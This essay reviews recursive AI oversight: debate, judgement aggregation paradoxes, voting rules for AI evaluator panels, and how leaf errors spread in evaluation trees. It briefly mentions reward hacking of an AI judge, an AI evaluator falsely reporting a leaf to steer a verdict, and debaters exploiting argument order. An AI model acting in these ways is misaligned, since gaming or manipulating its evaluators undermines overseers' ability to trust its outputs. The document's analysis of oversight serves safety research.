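There is little evidence that cross-examination helps in practice. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples with human debaters, but did not report how often judges reached the right answer with and without it. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested it with AI debaters.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and then asking the opponent to commit to an answer. But the experiments it reviews mostly test whether debate helps a judge who can't read the whole text under discussion. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly.

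Newer experiments have tested other forms of debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models accuse different suspects in a detective story. They present facts, arguments and rebuttals over six alternating turns, but don't question copies of each other. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and the judge reads their speeches.

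Debate can be useful without cross-examination. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained models on mathematics problems using scores from an AI judge. When they trained a single model directly on the judge's scores, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and fell. With debate, both scores and accuracy rose. But mathematical terms usually have exact definitions, so debaters have few chances to use one word in two senses. A better test of cross-examination would use questions like the iceberg puzzle and compare how often judges reach the right answer when debaters can and can't question each other's copies.

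## How combining judgements can produce a contradiction

Cross-examination is a way to find contradictions between one debater's statements. But a panel of evaluators can also produce a contradiction even when each of them is honest and coherent, because the contradiction can come from how their judgements are combined.

Suppose three evaluators read the drug company's report. They all accept that the trial justifies approval if it shows a benefit and shows that the drug is safe, and not otherwise. They answer as follows:

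| | Is the benefit shown? | Is the drug safe? | Does the trial justify approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Evaluator 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Evaluator 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each evaluator's answers are consistent. Each of the two conditions for approval has majority support, but most evaluators reject approval because only evaluator 1 accepts both conditions. The others in each majority accept just one.

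The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this contradiction, called the doctrinal paradox, in 1986 for courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Two of three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both, so only one finds the defendant liable. The paradox has also come up in real courts. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) traces it to Arizona v. Fulminante, a US Supreme Court case about whether a confession was coerced.

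The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that the problem is not specific to law, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, showed in general terms that it can occur whenever a group votes on claims that constrain each other. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different condition, so every condition wins by two votes to one, even though all three employees oppose the sacrifice. Similarly, a tree with three critical leaves could approve a drug that every evaluator would reject.

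*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. A rough calculation suggests that the number of leaves matters a great deal. If 60% of a large panel accept each of two critical leaves, and members judge each leaf independently, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% accept both, so the paradox is almost certain. It disappears once more than 71% accept each leaf. With 50 critical leaves, however, only 36% of the panel accept them all even if 98% accept each one.

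Real judgements are less independent than this. A lenient evaluator tends to accept most leaves and a strict one tends to reject many, so the same people often make up the majorities and the paradox becomes rarer. The halo effect also makes the paradox rarer, but an evaluator's judgements may then all be wrong together.

### The List–Pettit theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit considered a group of two or more people who judge two separate claims, P and Q, along with the claims "both P and Q" and "not both P and Q". They proved that no rule for combining the judgements can meet all of these conditions:

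| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of coherent judgements that the evaluators might give. |
| Anonymity | The result doesn't depend on which evaluator gave which set of judgements. |
| Systematicity | The result for each claim depends only on who accepted that claim, and in the same way for every claim. |
| Completeness | The group accepts either each claim or its negation. |
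| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its negation. |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted. |

The drug panel shows why. Let P be "the benefit is shown" and Q be "the drug is safe". Under anonymity and systematicity, the rule's verdict on a claim can depend only on how many evaluators accept it. Two evaluators accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both", so the rule must accept all three claims or none of them.

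The rule breaks a condition whether the group accepts all three of P, Q and "not both" or none of them. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because "both" follows from P and Q. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", but P follows from "both" and the group has not accepted P.

The argument extends to any larger odd number of evaluators by adding them in pairs, where one accepts P, Q and "both", and the other rejects P and Q and accepts "not both". Each pair adds one supporter to P, Q and "not both", so their totals stay equal. For two evaluators, suppose one accepts both P and Q while the other accepts only P. Then "both" and "not both" have one supporter each, so the rule must accept the two claims together or accept neither. The same reasoning applies to larger even numbers of evaluators.

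Nothing in the proof depends on a threshold of one half. The theorem therefore also applies to rules that require two-thirds support or unanimity.

### What a tree would have to give up

A system could give up universal domain and rely on its evaluators to disagree only in ways that don't produce a contradiction. Majority voting is safe if the evaluators can be ordered so that, for each claim, all those who accept it come before or after all those who reject it. With an odd number of evaluators, the majority then always agrees with the middle evaluator, whose judgements are coherent. Evaluators who differed only in strictness would fit this pattern, but real evaluators don't fit it exactly. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, the usually more lenient model was the stricter one in about a quarter of the disagreements. Discussion might bring the evaluators' views closer together, but would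 also make their errors less independent.

Without anonymity, the system could trust one evaluator more than the others, but giving a stronger model a few extra votes isn't enough to avoid the contradiction. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reports a later theorem by Pauly and van Hees showing that, if the other conditions stay in place, the only rules left are those under which one evaluator decides everything. The rest of the panel then no longer serves as a check on that evaluator. A milder option is to let one evaluator decide only when the panel's judgements conflict, although this also breaks systematicity.

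Without completeness, the system can leave contested claims open. It might accept a claim only if the share of evaluators who support it is

share > (k − 1) / k

where *k* is the size of the largest set of claims that conflict only when taken all together. In the drug example, the claims "the benefit is shown", "the drug is safe" and "the trial does not justify approval" form such a set, so *k* is 3 and each claim needs more than two-thirds support. Any three groups of that size must have a member in common. If the panel accepted all three claims, that person would have accepted a contradiction, which a coherent evaluator never does.

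Requiring this much agreement leaves many questions unanswered. A panel of three would have to be unanimous, and the panel in the example would settle nothing. With 50 critical leaves, *k* is 51 and each claim needs more than 98% support. The system could send the unanswered questions to a person, but there may be too many.

List and Pettit see little use in giving up consistency or deductive closure. A group that finds the drug effective and safe but refuses to draw the conclusion that follows offers no guidance on whether to approve it.

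The remaining condition is systematicity, which most oversight trees already violate. The evaluators judge only the leaves, and an aggregation rule derives the answer at the root from those judgements. The result is coherent as long as the leaves are logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them is possible. List considers relaxing this kind of condition arguably the most compelling way to avoid the contradiction. However, someone must decide which questions are the leaves, and there may be more than one reasonable choice.

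### Voting on leaves or on verdicts

A panel of evaluators can reach a single verdict in two main ways. In premise-based voting, the panel votes on each leaf and the aggregation rule combines the winning answers. In conclusion-based voting, the rule combines each evaluator's leaf judgements into that evaluator's verdict, and the panel votes on the verdicts. The drug panel approves the drug under premise-based voting and rejects it under conclusion-based voting.

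When every leaf must pass, conclusion-based voting is more cautious than premise-based voting. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes that premise-based voting accepts every such conclusion that conclusion-based voting accepts. If most evaluators accept all the leaves, then most accept each one. When one passing leaf is enough, premise-based voting is more cautious, because the panel might reject every leaf even though most evaluators accept at least one.

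Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, use premise-based voting to grade the work of AI agents. Five models judge each criterion, which passes if more than half of them pass it. The score is then

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where each *w* is a criterion's weight and each *v* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The weights add up to 100, and the work passes if S reaches a set threshold.

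This rule can also produce a verdict that no evaluator supports. Suppose three criteria have equal weights and the threshold is 70:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator 1** | Pass | Pass | Fail | 67 |
| **Evaluator 2** | Pass | Fail | Pass | 67 |
| **Evaluator 3** | Pass | Fail | Pass | 67 |
| **Evaluator 4** | Fail | Pass | Pass | 67 |
| **Evaluator 5** | Fail | Pass | Fail | 33 |
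| **Majority** | Pass | Pass | Pass | 100 |

By their own scores, all five evaluators would fail the work, but the panel gives it full marks.

Close votes like these were uncommon when Looram and colleagues used large models, which split three to two on an average of 8.9% of criteria. A panel of small models split that way on about 30%. The 75 tasks had only 132 criteria, fewer than two per task, so there were few chances for an example like this one to occur. There are many more chances in a tree with dozens of leaves.

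Premise-based voting suits recursive oversight because no evaluator has to judge the whole task. Different panels can judge different leaves, and the record shows which requirement failed. But there may be no evaluator who accepts every step leading to the verdict. In the drug example, only evaluator 1 believes both premises, so the other two have no reason of their own to approve the drug.

Conclusion-based voting avoids this, since every vote for approval comes from an evaluator who accepts the reasons for it. But each evaluator has to answer the question at every leaf, which a person may not have time to do. An AI model could do it in many separate sessions. A system could run the entire tree once with each of three models and take the majority verdict. This needs no more judgements than having all three models vote on every leaf.

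The methods also differ in how easily an evaluator can manipulate them. For example, evaluator 3, who thinks the drug is safe but sees no benefit, might want to block approval. Under premise-based voting, evaluator 3 can falsely call the drug unsafe. The safety leaf then fails by two votes to one, and the system rejects the drug. Under conclusion-based voting, evaluator 3 already votes against approval and gains nothing by lying. This difference could matter if an AI evaluator has its own reasons to prefer one verdict.

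### The same problem with numbers

Numerical judgements can conflict in the same way. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. GDP is the product of the other two, and each expert's figures respect this:

| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
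| **Expert 1** | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| **Expert 2** | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| **Expert 3** | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| **Median** | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |
| **Average** | €103,000 | 30 million | €3,016 billion |

Multiplying the two medians gives €2,756 billion, but the median GDP is €2,900 billion. Multiplying the two averages gives €3,090 billion, but the average GDP is €3,016 billion. Dietrich and List prove a theorem, similar to List and Pettit's, for such cases, where three or more quantities constrain each other.

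Premise-based aggregation restores consistency. The group can take the median output per worker and the median number of workers, then multiply them to get GDP. But the result depends on which quantities the group treats as premises. If it instead divides the median GDP by the median number of workers, output per worker is about €111,500 rather than €106,000. Dietrich and List warn that in a complex system such as the economy or the climate, there may be no clear way to tell premises from conclusions.

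Some trees, such as those in PaperBench, avoid the problem because they combine scores only by weighted averaging. If several evaluators graded the same attempt, averaging their scores on each leaf would give the same root score as averaging their root scores. The two methods can give different results when a system takes a majority vote, applies a pass mark or uses critical items.

### Which method is right more often

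Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem gives a reason to use a panel. If each member is right more than half the time and members make errors independently, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. The theorem applies to a single yes-or-no question. When there are several leaves, the result can depend on whether the panel votes on each leaf or on the final answer.

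Suppose three evaluators are each right about each leaf 80% of the time, independently of each other and of their other judgements. A majority is then right about a given leaf 89.6% of the time. If the drug is both effective and safe, premise-based voting approves it with probability 0.896 × 0.896 = 80.3%. A single evaluator accepts both leaves with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so conclusion-based voting approves the drug only 70.5% of the time. The same reasoning gives the other cases:

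| True state of the drug | Premise-based voting is right | Conclusion-based voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Effective and safe | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only effective, or only safe | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Premise-based voting is better at approving good drugs, and conclusion-based voting is slightly better at rejecting bad ones. If every drug has at most one flaw, premise-based voting is right more often overall when more than a fifth of the drugs have no flaw. Someone who considers a wrong approval much worse than a wrong rejection might still prefer conclusion-based voting.

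Larger panels widen the gap between the two voting methods when evaluators are less accurate. If each evaluator is right about a leaf 65% of the time, only about 42% of them accept both leaves for a good drug. As the panel grows, conclusion-based voting becomes increasingly certain to reject the drug, while premise-based voting becomes increasingly certain to approve it.

*Democracy and Argument* (Rabinowicz and Bovens, 2004) used the jury theorem to compare the two methods. It found that premise-based voting is clearly better if the aim is to reach the truth without any mistakes on the way. If only the final answer matters, premise-based voting is still usually better, but conclusion-based voting sometimes does better because errors can cancel out. For example, an evaluator who wrongly thinks that a safe but useless drug is effective and dangerous will still correctly reject it.

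In oversight, the reasons for a verdict often matter as well as the verdict itself. A company that learns only that its drug failed won't know what to fix, and if it is given the wrong reason, it may fix the wrong thing.

All these figures assume that the evaluators err independently, but AI models often don't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and estimated that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Dietrich and List similarly conclude, on theoretical grounds, that when evaluators share evidence or other influences that sometimes mislead them all, a larger panel can still help, but its accuracy levels off below 100%. The choice between voting methods may therefore matter less than finding evaluators who make different mistakes.

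### When the order decides the outcome

Some systems settle questions one at a time and treat earlier answers as fixed. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) analyses one such rule. The group follows the majority on each question unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, which it then accepts.

This rule always avoids contradictions, but the outcome can depend on the order. With the same three evaluators as before, the drug panel could reach any of these results:

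| Order of questions | Benefit shown? | Safe? | Approval justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, safety, approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval, benefit, safety | Yes | No | No |
| Approval, safety, benefit | No | Yes | No |

In the second row, the panel has already rejected approval and accepted the benefit, so the rule requires it to conclude that the drug isn't safe, although most evaluators think it is. In the third row, the panel reaches the same verdict for a different reason, so anyone who relied on the recorded reasons would form a different view of the drug.

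In List's own example, three members of a government vote on whether to spend more on education, health and defence. They agree that all three increases together would require higher taxes. Each spending increase has majority support, but all three members oppose a tax increase. If they vote on taxes first, they keep taxes low and have to give up whichever spending increase they vote on last. If they vote on taxes last, they have to accept a tax increase that nobody wants.

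List proves that two orders can lead to opposite answers on a claim exactly when the starting judgements are jointly inconsistent in a way that supports both answers. This also applies to a single evaluator. One of List's examples is a person who finds each of these claims plausible:

- Young people should be free to decide what to do after school.
- If so, compulsory national service isn't justifiable.
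- National service reduces crime among young people.
- If so, it is justifiable.

Starting with the first two claims leads the person to reject national service, while starting with the last two leads them to accept it. Both arguments use only valid steps and premises that the person was inclined to accept. In a debate, a debater who chooses the order of the argument could exploit this without making any claim that the judge would reject on its own.

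Premise-based voting decides the leaves first and the root last. This is reasonable if the leaves are the grounds for the root. But it gives whoever designs the tree some power over the verdict, even if every evaluator's views stay the same.

### Three claims that pass every pairwise check

The contradictions so far involve a conclusion and the premises for it. Claims on an equal footing can also conflict. Suppose one patient in the drug trial developed a liver problem (A), stopped taking the drug (B) and started an antibiotic (C). The investigators didn't record the dates clearly, and three evaluators reconstruct the order differently:

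| | Order of events | A before B? | B before C? | C before A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator 1** | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Evaluator 2** | B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Evaluator 3** | C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Majority** | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's three claims form a cycle, so they are inconsistent, although any two of them can be true together. Condorcet discovered the same pattern in elections, where a majority can prefer one candidate to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

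When the same coherent evaluators vote on every claim, checking claims in pairs will miss any contradiction that majority voting creates. Any two majorities of one panel share at least one member, who accepts both claims, so the two claims must be compatible. Every such contradiction therefore involves at least three claims. Checking three at a time can also miss a contradiction. For example, the claims that A came before B, B before C, C before D, and D before A cannot all be true, but any three of them are compatible.

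Such a conflict can lead a system to accept two root claims that can't both be true. Suppose someone first asks whether the liver problem began before the patient started the antibiotic. The system splits this into two leaves: whether the problem began before the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether the patient stopped taking it before starting the antibiotic. The panel answers yes to both, so the root answer is also yes, which means the antibiotic can't have caused the problem.

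Later, someone else asks whether the patient started the antibiotic before the liver problem began. The system treats the question as a leaf, and the same panel says yes, so the antibiotic remains a possible cause. The two verdicts contradict each other, although the evaluators haven't changed their minds and the judgements within each tree are consistent. The conflict is visible only when someone compares the two trees.

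### When one evaluator's verdict doesn't fit its own judgements

The theorems assume that each evaluator is coherent, but AI evaluators may not be. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's overall verdict follows from its judgements on separate criteria. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of Chatbot Arena. Four models compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same response.

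The researchers looked for the weights that best predicted each model's overall verdict from its five criterion scores:

overall = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + b₃f₃ + b₄f₄ + b₅f₅ + error

Here each *f* is a criterion score and each *b* is a number chosen to make the errors as small as possible. They also tried a more flexible formula, in which criteria could interact, and kept whichever fitted better. The remaining error is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't explain:

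| Evaluator | Unexplained share of variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the criterion scores were almost useless for predicting the verdict. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

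A large unexplained share doesn't prove that a model contradicted itself. The models were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A model might reasonably give more weight to correctness on a mathematics question and to style on a request for a poem, but a single formula for all the questions would count some of this difference as error. Also, when the software couldn't find an answer in a model's response, it recorded "no preference", which could weaken the link further. In the worst cases, though, these explanations would have to account for a very large share of the variation.

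The mismatch almost disappeared in the benchmark's final rankings, where the criteria explained more than 99% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to the method that turns individual verdicts into rankings, which they argue hides the uncertainty. Much of the random error would also cancel out over hundreds of questions.

This affects how to carry out conclusion-based voting. A system can ask each evaluator for an overall verdict or calculate one from the evaluator's leaf judgements. A calculated verdict always follows from the stated reasons. But an evaluator may depart from its criteria because it has noticed a real problem that none of them covers, and a calculated verdict would omit that problem.

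## How leaf errors and disagreements reach the root

A coherent aggregation rule can still produce a wrong verdict if some of the leaf judgements are wrong. The effect of a wrong leaf depends on the rule. One mistake moves the root by 2% if the root is the average of 50 leaves, but it can decide the verdict if every leaf must pass.

### When every answer must be right

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a mathematical study of how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, gives a formula for trees in which every answer must be right:

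r(d) = c × r(d − 1)^b

Here r(d) is the probability of a right answer to a question with *d* levels below it, and *b* is the number of subquestions under each question. If errors are independent, all *b* subquestions get right answers with probability r(d − 1)^b. The system must then combine them correctly, which it does with probability *c*. A leaf has no levels below it, so r(0) is simply the reliability of a leaf, *p*. Applying the formula level by level gives

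r(d) = c^((b^d − 1)/(b − 1)) × p^(b^d)

The exponent of *p* is the number of leaves, and the exponent of *c* is the number of times the system combines answers. Both grow exponentially with depth.

Suppose the drug company's report is sound, and the tree has three branches with three leaves each. All nine leaves should pass, and evaluators judge each one correctly 95% of the time. A program combines the answers, so *c* is 1. Each branch then passes with probability 0.95³ = 86%, and the root passes with probability 0.95⁹ = 63%. If evaluators also combined the answers at the three branches and the root, and were right 95% of the time at each, the root would pass only 51% of the time. With a third level, and so 27 leaves, it would pass 25% of the time even if the answers were always combined correctly.

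Suppose two teams evaluate the report independently. The probability that one passes it and the other doesn't is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 47%, so evaluators who are right about 19 leaves in 20 can still contradict each other almost half the time.

The rule is much better at rejecting bad work. If one of the nine leaves should fail, the system approves the drug only when an evaluator misses that flaw and the evaluators judge the other eight leaves correctly. This happens with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁸ = 3.3%, so two independent teams contradict each other only 6% of the time. This may be why designers choose a strict rule. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), for instance, any failed step in an AI agent's work fails the step above it by default, and so on up to the root.

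Voting at each leaf removes most false rejections if the votes are independent. A majority of three is right about a leaf 99.3% of the time, so the sound report passes 94% of the time and two teams contradict each other only 12% of the time. This takes 27 judgements instead of nine. With conclusion-based voting, the same 27 judgements would pass the report only 69% of the time, because single leaf errors would produce wrong verdicts before the vote.

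Passing votes through several levels can lose information. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, analysed nine yes-or-no votes on one question, collected in three groups of three. If each group reports only its majority, the verdict differs from the majority of all nine in 54 of the 512 possible patterns of votes. For example, if two groups vote yes by two to one and the third votes no unanimously, the verdict is yes even though only four of the nine voters chose it. When each voter is right 80% of the time, reporting majorities raises the error rate from 2.0% to 3.0%. The groups can avoid this problem by reporting their number of yes votes instead.

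All these figures change if errors aren't independent. Suppose both teams use the same AI model, and it makes the same mistakes each time. The two verdicts then always agree, so the system looks perfect if only consistency is measured, but both verdicts wrongly reject 37% of sound reports. Voting at the leaves doesn't help, because all three votes are the same.

Errors at different leaves of one tree may also be related. Aksu shows that if they can be related in any way, the root's reliability is between 1 minus the sum of the leaf error rates and the reliability of the least reliable leaf. For the nine leaves, that range is 55% to 95%. The best case occurs when an evaluator who gets one leaf wrong gets them all wrong, since all the errors fall in the same 5% of evaluations. Related leaves do more harm when each one can lower the score separately. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer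 Use Agents* (2026) warns that when criteria depend on each other, a single early error lowers the score several times.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In 2020 Ought tested a tree of this kind with human evaluators. In each trial, an expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations to rebut each step.

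Each evaluator saw only one step of the argument. Some read the subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was if they were all true. Others read the quotations and estimated how likely a subclaim was. Ought accepted a root claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid, so one weak step was enough to reject it.

Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, evaluators saw the claim with no evidence. At depth 1, they saw quotations that supported it directly, and at depth 2, the argument had subclaims between the claim and the quotations. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on the 49 trees it analysed, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones.

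Several people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile, and passed the step if the result was above a threshold. A low percentile gives sceptics more influence. Ought picked the percentile and threshold separately for each depth, after seeing the data, to maximise recall (the share of true claims that the system accepts) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%.

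| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steps** | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| **Judgements** | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| **True claims accepted** | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| **False claims accepted** | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| **Accuracy** | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| **Recall** | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| **Precision** | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The evidence helped participants judge the claims. Without it, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they were right about only 20 of 51 claims. But the experiment can't show that subclaims helped further. Accuracy was close at depths 1 and 2, and the published counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, so they don't cover quite the same claims as the depth 2 counts. Some evaluators at depth 2 also had more text to read.

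People disagreed widely about single steps. Most steps had an average estimate above 50%, even when the claim was false, so averaging would have let more false claims through. At depth 2, Ought chose the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so one very sceptical evaluator could usually get a claim rejected. A very weak step was evidence that the root claim was false. At the 25th percentile, nine trees with false root claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree with a true root claim. The other 16 trees with false root claims had no such step.

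The choice of settings had a large effect on the results at depth 2, although the judgements stayed the same:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The last setting was barely more accurate than rejecting every claim, which would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The first setting's precision of 0.90 comes from only ten accepted claims, nine true and one false. Accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.82. Because there were so few claims and the settings were fitted afterwards, the best figures probably overstate how well the method would do on new reviews.

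The figures for the middle setting imply that Ought accepted 12 true claims and eight false ones. In its text, Ought counts nine false positives and lists nine trees, but nine would give a precision of 0.57. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the conclusions.

With the middle setting, half of the true claims failed. The trees had 4.2 steps on average, so by the reliability formula this could happen even if each step had an 85% chance of passing. The experts who built the trees also made mistakes, which contributed to eight of the 12 failures. Six of the true claims rested on indirect or ambiguous evidence, such as a long description that makes a film sound good although no single sentence praises it.

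The false claims that got through usually had a gap in the argument that nobody noticed. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The evaluators missed this, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations. Other false claims got through because of quotations taken out of context, like those about the supposed high-school activists.

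Ought's own staff wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to pick claims that suited trees of depth 2. Claims that need longer arguments might give quite different results.

### Later experiments with smaller questions

A similar experiment with AI evaluators had better results. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a system for checking mathematical proofs. It splits a proof in two and then splits each half again, so at depth two a model looks for errors in up to seven pieces: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters. A second model call checks each alleged error, and the system rejects the proof if this check confirms that any of them is serious.

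Without the second check, this rule would reject too many good proofs. If a model wrongly reports an error in 20% of the pieces of valid proofs, and errors are independent, only 0.8⁷ = 21% of valid seven-piece proofs would pass. If the second check dismisses nine in ten of the false reports, the error rate falls to 2% and 0.98⁷ = 87% pass.

Nie and colleagues compared the system with a vote among 16 judgements of the whole proof, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the system caught 70% of invalid proofs on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, compared with 38% for the vote. On research problems, it caught 58%, compared with 36%. Splitting the proofs further helped up to about depth two, after which the gains levelled off.

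Results were less stable at the strictest setting, which did not allow the system to reject any valid proofs. On the Putnam problems, the system then caught no invalid proofs either, because a false alarm on some valid proof always scored too high. Training the second model to recognise serious errors raised the share of invalid proofs caught at this setting from 0% to 86%. On the research problems, increasing the number of votes on each alleged error from 10 to 30 raised the share from 39% to 57%. As in Ought's experiment, the researchers chose the thresholds using the same data they tested the system on.

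Ought's evaluators saw only a few hundred characters, while these models always had the whole proof and focused on one piece of it. The models could therefore notice when a quotation was misleading or a step relied on something elsewhere in the proof. This only works if a single evaluator can read the entire text, which isn't always possible in recursive oversight.

Both experiments suggest that making leaf judgements more reliable is worth a lot of effort. In the nine-leaf tree, raising each leaf's reliability from 95% to 98% would raise the root's from 63% to 83%. One way to improve reliability is to give evaluators fewer leaves at a time. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 116 criteria for one of PaperBench's attempts to reproduce a paper. Its agreement with experts was a kappa of 0.60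 when it judged all the criteria in one request and 0.79 when they were divided among several. Giving the single request as much computation as all the smaller ones together made no difference.

They also tested the 22 questions that reviewers answer when assessing a clinical trial with RoB 2. On 187 trials, asking one question at a time raised the kappa of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.34 to 0.42, but stronger models didn't improve. Larger groups sometimes work better than very small ones. In one test with PaperBench criteria, groups of 32 reached a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one criterion at a time.

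### When changing the rule makes little difference

Changing how Ought combined its judgements changed the results considerably. An October 2026 study found almost no effect. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, had two models judge AI responses on lists of criteria, then combined the same leaf judgements in four ways. They measured how often the resulting scores picked the better of two responses:

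| Method of combining | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all leaves | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Weighted averages at each level of the tree | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Average of all leaves with a different set of weights | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Averages at each level with a different set of weights | 72.5% | 71.3% |

No method was best for both models, and the largest difference was about two percentage points.

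The two results are compatible because all four of these methods take averages, so none lets a single failed leaf decide the outcome. The comparison also has no pass mark, so an evaluator who is too lenient raises both scores and may still pick the right winner. Ought had to accept or reject each claim by itself, which meant a small change in the threshold could turn one step from a pass into a fail and reverse the verdict.

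The nine-leaf tree shows how large the difference can be, even when the evaluators are equally accurate. Suppose one report should pass all nine leaves and another only six, and evaluators are again right 95% of the time. If the system counts the passes, the better report gets the higher score 98.5% of the time. If every leaf must pass, the better report fails 37% of the time. In those cases the worse report almost always fails too, so the system can't tell them apart.

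Averages therefore hide leaf errors, and another test by Qian and colleagues suggests there were many. They made small edits to good responses so that each one violated certain criteria, then asked the same two models which criteria it violated. An answer counted as correct only if the model found every violation and reported no others. When the models judged each leaf separately, they answered correctly for only 12% to 41% of responses, depending on the model and the type of edit.

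The same test shows that errors can also spread downwards. In one version, the model first decided which branches of the tree might contain a violation and then judged only the leaves on those branches. If it wrongly ruled out a branch, it never judged the leaves there. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, and the drop was largest when the violations were on several branches, where DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 24% to 16%. Having the model judge every leaf, but also showing it the headings above each one, raised accuracy to 28%.

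Rules matter more when they determine whether one judgement can overrule others. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) compared ways to choose among several AI answers to the same question. On 300 factual questions, letting a model pick its favourite gave 15.7% correct answers, barely more than the 15.3% from taking the most common answer. Under a stricter rule, the favourite replaced the most common answer only if the favourite appeared word for word in the source documents and the most common answer didn't. This gave 17.3%, or five more correct answers than the model's unrestricted choice. However, the stricter rule could sometimes use a newly worked-out answer unavailable to the other methods, so the rule alone may not explain the whole gain.

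### How far evaluators share their errors

Voting at the leaves raised the root's reliability from 63% to 94% only because the votes were independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang measured how independent repeated votes by one AI model are. They used a correlation that is 0 if an error in one vote does not change the chance of an error in the next, and 1 if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax's models.

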